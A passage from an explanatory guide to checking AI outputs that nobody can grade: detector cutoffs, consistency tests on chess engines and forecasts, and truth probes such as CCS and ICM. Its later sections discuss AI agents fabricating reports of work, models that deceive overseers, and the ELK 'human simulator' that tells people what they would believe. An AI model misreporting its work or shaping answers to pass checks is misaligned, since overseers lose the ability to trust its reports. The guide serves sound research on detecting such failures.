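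Costs also determine how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose it produces a suspicion score, and the publisher can choose among three cutoffs:

- **Low:** catches 99% of fabrications and flags 20% of sound papers.
- **Middle:** catches 95% and flags 5%.
- **High:** catches 70% and flags 0.5%.

The table applies them to the 27,700 papers, counting each false alarm as 1 unit of cost.

| Cutoff | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 2,000 |
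|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5,520 | 5,540 | 5,620 | **7,520** |
| Middle | 5 | 1,380 | 1,480 | **1,880** | 11,380 |
| High | 30 | 138 | **738** | 3,138 | 60,138 |

The middle cutoff becomes better than the high one when a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low cutoff becomes the best at about 1,035 times. For claims in AI-written papers, these ratios are only 0.7 and 14. A cutoff that suits a journal with mostly honest authors would therefore miss far too many fabrications in a collection of AI-written papers.

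### When an output breaks a hard rule

In principle, a violated hard constraint needs no such weighing, because no correct output can break the rule. But the check itself can fail if the software misreads a table or applies the rule to figures that cover different years.

Even a small rate of software misreadings matters when fabrications are rare. Suppose a rule catches 10% of the papers with a fabricated reference, and the software misreads 1 in 1,000 sound papers as breaking it. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.001, or 100, so a reported violation in a paper from early 2026 has only a 27% chance of being real. A person can usually rule out a misreading in a minute or two by repeating the calculation from the original text. If the violation is still there, the paper contains an error, but not necessarily a fabrication, since a typing mistake can also break a hard rule.

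### What to do after a flag

1. **Recompute.** Repeat the check with the original figures, and confirm the units, the rounding and the group sizes.
2. **Ask for the record.** For a calculation or experiment, this means the data, the code and the log from the system that ran it.
3. **Look up the source.** Search for the title as well as the identifier, then read the passage that should support the claim.
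4. **Escalate.** If the claim matters and is still unresolved, pass it to an expert or an editor with the evidence from the first three steps.

The third step has to separate inventions from careless citations, which are far more common. Studies cited in the Lancet letter found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, so a mismatch with a catalogue is weak evidence of fabrication. Topaz and colleagues describe a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". It probably referred to a real article whose longer title spells out "ID" as "intellectual disabilities".

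Editors disagree about what to do after confirming a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that the paper should be retracted because its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on whether the invented references are central to the conclusions, and that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two are incidental. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one paper on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

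A checker should also record whether each flag was correct. These records show the detector's precision on the material at hand, but not what it misses. To find that out, the checker has to check a random sample of unflagged outputs the same way.

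## Testing answers that nobody can grade: chess and forecasts

Estimating a fabrication rate requires checking a sample of answers, but nobody can check the answers to some questions. The best chess engines play far better than any human, so even a grandmaster can't reliably say whether an engine has judged a difficult position correctly. A forecast about 2035 can't be checked until then. Fluri and colleagues tested both kinds of answer by looking for sets of answers that couldn't all be right.

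### Four rules for a chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. It explores possible continuations of a game and gives the position a value between −1 and 1, which is the result it expects for the player whose turn it is. A certain win is 1, a draw is 0 and a certain loss is −1. People can't check most of these values directly, but a beginner can understand four rules that the values should follow:

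- If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change its value. Pawns would break this rule because they move in only one direction.
- If the players exchange positions, so that White has Black's setup and Black has White's, the value stays the same.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the expected result.
- If the engine plays the move it considers best, the expected result stays nearly the same.

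The first three rules are hard constraints. The fourth allows small changes, because the result becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. Leela always scores a position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so under the last two rules a value of 0.3 before the move should become −0.3 after it.

To test the first rule, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces and no pawns, because such positions are rare in master games. They tested the other rules on 400,000 positions from master games. The table shows the share of positions in which two values that should have matched differed by more than a certain amount.

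| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Best move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). When two values that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one is wrong by at least 0.25, whatever the true value is. The rotation and reflection rule had more chances to fail than the others because the researchers tried several versions of each position and recorded the largest difference.

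In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. You can't tell from most violations which of the two estimates is wrong, but here a person could see that the recommended move was a blunder.

The choice of positions affects the failure rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, reviews earlier tests of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. On more than 40,000 positions, Stockfish deviated from every rule the testers tried. It was much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. Leela's rate of 0.09% comes from random positions, so it may overstate how often Leela would fail this way in a real game.

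### More search and better-aimed tests

Leela searched 400 possible positions, or nodes, for each value in the table. Increasing this to 3,200, eight times as many, made Leela stronger and more consistent. Under the best-move rule, the share of differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and Fluri and colleagues report that failures of various sizes became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. As the search grew, failures fell in nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, making failures ten times rarer would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

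The researchers also searched for failures more deliberately, using a version of Leela with 1,600 nodes. Their program began with 1,000 random positions and measured how much rotating the board by 180 degrees changed Leela's value for each one. It kept the positions with the largest changes, combined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again. It examined 50,000 positions in each of three runs, the same number as a random search.

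| Difference in value | Random search | Directed search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The directed search found fewer small failures than the random search but many more large ones. The researchers report an improvement of up to nine times, which matches the last row, where the failure rate is 0.09% in the first directed run and 0.01% in the random search. Those rates correspond to only about 45 and five positions, so the factor is rough, and it was closer to 20 in the second run. A low failure rate on random positions therefore doesn't show that serious failures are hard to find. The researchers expect that as models improve, some failures may become so rare that only a directed search will find them.

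A stronger player isn't always more consistent. The researchers tested two versions of Stockfish, adjusting how far each one searched until both played about as well as Leela with 400 nodes. The version that evaluated positions with a neural network examined 81,000 nodes, while the version that used rules written by chess experts needed 4.1 million. Under the best-move rule, 1.1% of the neural-network version's values changed by more than 0.5, compared with 0.2% for the rule-based version. When the researchers limited the rule-based version to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 1.2%, so the longer search had probably made it more consistent. These rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily rates a position as a certain win.

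An engine that gave every position a value of 0 would pass all four tests and be useless.

### Bail decisions and human rights cases

Legal decisions can be hard to grade for a different reason. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether releasing that person would have been safe. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each suspect should get bail. They then created worse versions of each record, for example by adding an earlier crime, and better versions, for example by replacing a felony with a misdemeanor.

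For 78 suspects (5%), the model's decision moved in the wrong direction. In one case it would have granted bail only if the suspect had committed an additional crime. Only ten of the 78 were reversals between yes and no, and the others involved the answer "undecided". The rule behind this test is a principle of fairness that logic alone doesn't require. In the main test, the researchers asked about bail rather than whether the suspect would reoffend, because an extra past crime could conceivably make reoffending less likely. They also tried the other question and found similar inconsistencies.

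They also tested a small model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Paraphrasing a random fact in a case changed the prediction only when the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. When they instead paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. As in chess, tests aimed at a likely weakness found far more failures than random tests did.

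### Rules for probabilities

Forecasts come as probabilities, and a forecaster's probabilities for related events must obey the laws of probability. A set that does is coherent. Three rules cover many practical cases:

- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- **Implication:** if A can't happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)
- **Conditional probability:** P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a company a 60% chance of launching a new drug by 2030, and gives the drug a 50% chance of earning a billion dollars a year if that happens. The chance that both happen should then be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If the model gives a 40% chance of both happening, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

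The implication rule is easy to misapply. "At least half of the world's population will live in Asia in 2050" implies "Asia will have at least 3 billion people in 2050" only if the world has at least 6 billion people by then. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this example in the instructions for the model that screened its questions.

The rules also assume that a forecast doesn't influence the event. If a model's public forecast gives a bank a 70% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the model is asked privately how likely the bank is to survive, its answer would apply to a situation without that public forecast, so the two probabilities needn't add up to 100%.

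In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 sets of related questions about the future. The table shows how often each model's violation score was above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same question in other words | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probability | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

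The third rule covers quantities that can move in only one direction. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the world record for the 100 meters can't get slower.

GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on conditional probabilities. The researchers take this as a sign that complex checks may still expose errors after simple ones stop working. That may be right, but the scoring exaggerates the difference between the checks. For negation, a score of 0.2 means that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 120% or 80%. For conditional probabilities, the score is the square root of the gap between two products that should be equal, so a gap of only four percentage points gives 0.2.

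Random variation explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times in identical words, only 6% of the scores were above 0.2, compared with about 30% for paraphrases.

### Betting profit as a measure

Totals of 101% and 110% both break the negation rule, but 110% breaks it by more, so a checker needs to measure how badly forecasts conflict. One way is to treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. According to a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937, the probabilities are coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the largest guaranteed profit as its measure of incoherence.

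They asked models about the next day's return on a stock, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. In one case, the model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| The result is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| The result is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| The result is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833 and the third is 0.8167. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for 0.7833 / 3, or 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the third event for 0.8167 / 3, or 0.2722. If the result is between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the bought tickets and pays out the same amount on the sold one. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference, which is 0.0111 for each dollar staked.

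In general, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes bᵢ on each event, with a negative number for a bet against it, and the stakes may total at most 1 when counted without their signs. The measure is

profit = the largest value, over all allowed stakes, of minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The minimum over j is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, so the bettor is guaranteed at least that much. Without a limit on the stakes, the bettor could make an unlimited profit from any incoherence.

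The same number is also a lower bound on the model's largest error. It is the smallest ε for which changing each probability by at most ε can make the set coherent. In the example, we can do this by adding 0.0111 to each of the first two probabilities and subtracting 0.0111 from the third. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the model's three answers must be wrong by at least 0.0111, and it could be wrong by much more.

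Paleka and colleagues use a different version, in which the bookmaker adjusts the prices as bets come in. Their measure gives more weight to conflicts near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model gives one event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, then gives another event 89% and its opposite 1%. Both totals are off by ten percentage points, and both pairs yield a profit of 0.05 per dollar staked, but their measure scores the first pair 0.010 and the second 0.057. The second conflict is arguably worse, because an 89% chance leaves 11% for the opposite, and 11% and 1% are very different odds. The researchers count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, and the drug forecasts above score 0.011.

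### How the questions affect the result

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date, asking 14 related questions about each. They asked every question in a separate session, because most users would do the same. The most coherent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average profit of 0.0021 per dollar. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.1994. On average, then, at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more.

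Resampling would have missed most of GPT-OSS-120B's errors, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Averaging the repetitions made the forecasts only slightly more coherent. The contradictions appeared when the researchers compared answers to different questions.

Irrelevant notes made the model less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. One note mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. Two of the most harmful were a note expressing optimism about the stock and one offering an uninformed guess of 70%. Optimism might be a reason to raise a forecast, but a coherent forecaster would adjust the related forecasts to match.

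When the model received all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. A user who wants usable forecasts should therefore ask related questions together. But a model that receives them together can produce consistent numbers without having any more information about the stock, so a checker looking for errors should ask them separately.

Questions that link several events expose more conflicts. Adding 16 questions about how two stocks would move together raised the bettor's profit by 0.0024. We would expect some increase because extra questions give the bettor more options. But among sets of eight questions, those with closer logical links still allowed higher profits.

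The method also works for forecasts that nobody will be able to grade for years. For returns on a single day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the figure for the next day. The questions were also more complicated, so the longer horizon may not explain the difference. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts for events up to 2028.

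### Whether coherent models are more accurate

Once the events have happened, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated the models much more clearly than Brier scores did. Betting profits varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores.

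Several models' training data extended past the forecast dates, so the models may have memorized some of the stocks' actual returns. That would make their forecasts both more accurate and more coherent, which could inflate the correlation. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that no model memorized many of the returns.

Paleka and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2024 with up to 15 forecasters, built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used ten rules and two sets of questions, one from prediction markets and one based on news articles. A positive correlation in this table means forecasters that broke the rule less tended to have better Brier scores. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would satisfy the rule.

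| Rule | Market questions | News questions | Always 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The paper highlights correlations above 0.9, but only the conditional probability check reached that level, and only on the market questions. With so few forecasters, the highest of many correlations will be inflated, and the negative correlation for the negation check could easily be due to chance. Still, the conditional probability check predicted Brier scores well on both sets of questions. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, predicted them less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

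The last column suggests a reason. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can satisfy the negation rule by staying near 50%. The same strategy fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Always answering 50% satisfies seven of the ten rules. This explanation is incomplete, because the rule limiting P(A and B) is one of those seven and still had fairly high correlations of 0.68 and 0.54.

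### Why a coherent forecast can still be wrong

These correlations compare whole models. A more capable model tends to make fewer mistakes of every kind, so it contradicts itself less and forecasts better. So coherence can help someone choose between two models before any of the events have happened.

Consistency checking is much less useful for judging a single forecast. A model that gives rain a 90% chance and no rain 10% passes the negation test, and so does one that gives them 20% and 80%, though the two forecasts can't both be right. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also coherent.

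The size of a betting profit has the same limitation. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.0021 proves only that at least one forecast in a typical set was wrong by 0.2 percentage points or more. If the model underestimated the chance of a large fall by 20 percentage points and adjusted its other forecasts to match, the profit would be zero.

Even fairly good forecasters can be incoherent. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models of its time, broke the negation rule on more than half of the pairs they tested. So a violation shows a flaw in a set of forecasts, but the forecasts may still be useful.

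### Repairing one rule at a time

If incoherence reveals errors, removing it might make forecasts more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which was to tell GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and make sure its two answers added up to 100%. The share of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for conditional probabilities. The last increase is only five more of the 51 sets and may be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread to other rules.

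Paleka and colleagues built a more elaborate repair, the ArbitrageForecaster. It generates a question related to the original, such as its opposite, and asks the model both. It then replaces the two answers with the coherent pair that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against them, and reports the new answer to the original question.

This doesn't guarantee coherent forecasts. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repair combines the first two answers into about 55% for the first question and the last two into about 65% for the second, so the two questions still get different answers. Repeating the repair brings them closer, but the cost grows quickly. The researchers estimated that applying all ten rules with GPT-4o-mini would cost about 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four.

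They therefore repaired forecasts to satisfy only one or two rules at a time. The table shows the effect of four rounds of repair on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for the news questions. The weighted-average rule requires a forecast to equal the average of two others, one assuming that a second event happens and one assuming that it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case.

| Rule repaired | Average violation of that rule | Average violation of the conditional rule | Brier score |
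|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Same question in other words | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Weighted average | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the rule it targeted. But the negation repair more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs improved accuracy slightly. The researchers conclude that repairing violations of one rule doesn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy.

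### Finding the better of two conflicting forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why correcting an inconsistency can make an accurate forecast worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by 5% implies winning by 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The smallest adjustment that fixes this changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the adjustment has moved the first forecast away from the correct value.

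The repair still reduced the sum of the two squared errors, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second forecast moved closer to the truth. Moving to the nearest coherent set of forecasts always reduces the total squared error across the related questions, provided the rules apply. But the forecast that improves may be for a question the checker added for the test, while the forecast for the user's own question gets worse.

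The researchers tried several repairs on forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made using web searches. They used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and had another model write related questions for each one. These covered the opposite event, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains of events in which each implies the next. They then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to produce new forecasts from the related questions and GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning. The training rewarded accuracy on past events, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts.

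The table shows how each method changed the results. The Brier scores cover only the original questions, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations for opposites and alternatives | Violations for chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
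| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

When GPT-5.1 saw the questions and its original probabilities but not the reasoning behind them, it removed every rule violation the researchers measured, but its forecasts became less accurate. In another test, it could read that reasoning and was not told to satisfy the rules exactly. It removed few of the violations, but its Brier score improved by 5.8%. The evidence behind the forecasts apparently mattered more for accuracy than the rules did.

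Further tests of the trained model support the same conclusion. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Without the reward for consistency, the improvement was 9.7%, so that reward made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Even the related questions added little accuracy, since a version that instead read ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts for the same question still improved the Brier score by 8.9%.

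Someone who can't train a model can still average several forecasts. Averaging ten forecasts gave about two thirds of the trained model's improvement, and the remaining difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

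## What happens when a model is trained or motivated to be consistent

When Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model for consistency, its forecasts became more consistent but no more accurate. A lack of contradictions is stronger evidence that a model's statements are true when the model has not been trained to avoid them and has no incentive to hide a false statement.

### The hope that liars contradict themselves

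Suppose an AI agent falsely reports that it measured 40 water samples on Tuesday. Someone can ask when it started, which instrument it used, how long each sample took and where the results are. Ten such details form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 form 190. Because the agent is inventing the details, it has to make them fit together. If it had done the work, it could report each detail without comparing it with the others, because the facts would already agree.

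*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this hope for trained models. If training compares a model's answers across randomly chosen situations, the model can't predict which other answers each one must be consistent with. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

The hope that consistency checks will catch fabrications depends on four conditions. Working out a consistent story must be hard for the model, which becomes less likely as models improve. The checker must ask many questions that the model couldn't foresee, because the model could prepare for a fixed list. The model must answer without a record of what it said before. And some of the evidence must be outside the model's control, such as a laboratory's door log or an instrument's clock.

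Fresh sessions only partly meet the third condition. Two sessions with the same model are less independent than two human witnesses in separate rooms, because both draw on everything the model learned in training and can repeat the same self-consistent error. The fourth condition is more dependable. In the o3-mini case, multiplying the factors was enough to disprove the model's assurances.

### Searching inside a model for truth

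A checker who doubts what a model says could look at its internal activity instead. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this without knowing any correct answers. The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a signal inside the model that, like truth, reverses when a statement is negated.

1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
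2. Run the model on both texts and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" list from every "Yes" list, and do the same for "No", so that the final word matters less.
4. Train a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn each list into a probability that the text is true.

The probe computes p = σ(θ·φ + b). Here φ is the adjusted list, θ and b are numbers that training can change, and σ is a function that squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

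loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the negation rule for probabilities. The second is there because a probe that always answered 50% would satisfy the first.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the fourth row, cats are mammals, and according to the fifth they aren't, yet both have a perfect loss. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes". For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which uses the correct answers. They also outline a way to choose a reading without them, in principle.

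Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still reached 83.8% on that model.

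The model seems to represent the correct answer internally even when it outputs a wrong one, but the evidence is weak. Burns and colleagues noticed that putting correctly answered questions before the new question had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the errors. They didn't test any model that was actively lying.

### Other things that behave like truth

Properties other than truth also satisfy the negation rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question. For example, a probe could track whether a question begins with the letter A, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. Each question then matches one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss is zero. This probe answers "yes" to both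 "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers tested this with experiments. Each prompt asked whether a movie review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, with 100% accuracy.

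Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so the next prompts included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, which isn't the answer to the question either.

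In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text in question. It only showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Probes trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the models contained the right information, but training probes to be consistent didn't reliably extract it.

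The negation rule may have contributed little even to the original results. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that does not use the rule and finds the direction in which the paired lists differ most. It scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules would solve the problem. A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what many different people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can satisfy the same rules as knowledge. Burns has argued that a model contains only a few such truth-like features, so someone could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries adjusting groups of similar examples separately to reduce distractions like Alice.

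### Letting a model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement to logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives true/false labels to a large set of claims and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

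Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label, given the other claims and their labels. The weight α sets how much predictability counts.

The paper illustrates this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them true or false, but exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four. One of the four is correct, and another reverses all of its labels. Logic can't distinguish those two, and neither could the CCS loss, but the model's understanding of the word "harmless" makes the correct labels more probable.

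There are too many possible labelings to try them all, so the software starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models on new examples.

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
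|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | |

The supplied labels were correct answers except in the third row, where they were individual crowd workers' judgments. The last row is the most relevant to answers that people can't grade, because human judges got only 60% right. If the method had reproduced human judgments, it should have scored about 60% too.

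Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. The grader was a model from Anthropic's regular training process, so these scores don't directly measure truth.

The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, ICM did no better than guessing. Logical consistency also mattered less than you might expect from the method's name. Removing it lowered accuracy on misconceptions only moderately. On the helpfulness task, however, removing it almost always led to every claim getting the same label, which made the labels easy to predict from one another but uninformative.

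In another test, they made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, and these worked less well as examples for the model. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes fit that understanding too, and a search for coherence would tend to keep them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result. It treats ICM and several related methods as ways of finding answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability, and proves that this succeeds when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the data.

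*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested CCS, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and several other methods. Asked whether politicians' statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, the same weakness found earlier in CCS. Some tests used training sets in which nearly every example was correct or safe, as would be normal in a search for rare malicious code. Others mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only in part. The tests used Llama 3.1 models that judged each claim without writing out any reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

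### Reporting what a person would believe

Christiano and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a model has information that people can't get. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. After some actions, the camera would still show the diamond even though a thief had taken it, and the predictor would have to represent the theft to forecast the image correctly.

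People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

When the video fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training even favors the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

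A human simulator would be hard to catch with most of the checks in earlier sections. Its answers about the vault are consistent because a person's picture of the vault is consistent. It gives the same answer when asked again, and it answers follow-up questions as a sincere but mistaken person would. People's judgments do violate the laws of probability, so a perfect imitation of a person would fail some tests, but training against those tests could remove the failures.

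Comparing many cases can still reveal a difference. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the actions include a step that people can see but don't understand. The predictor assigns a 49% chance that this step leads to camera tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is really safe, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. When it does, people consider tampering and real safety equally likely explanations.

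| Reported over many cases | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | about 25% | about 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

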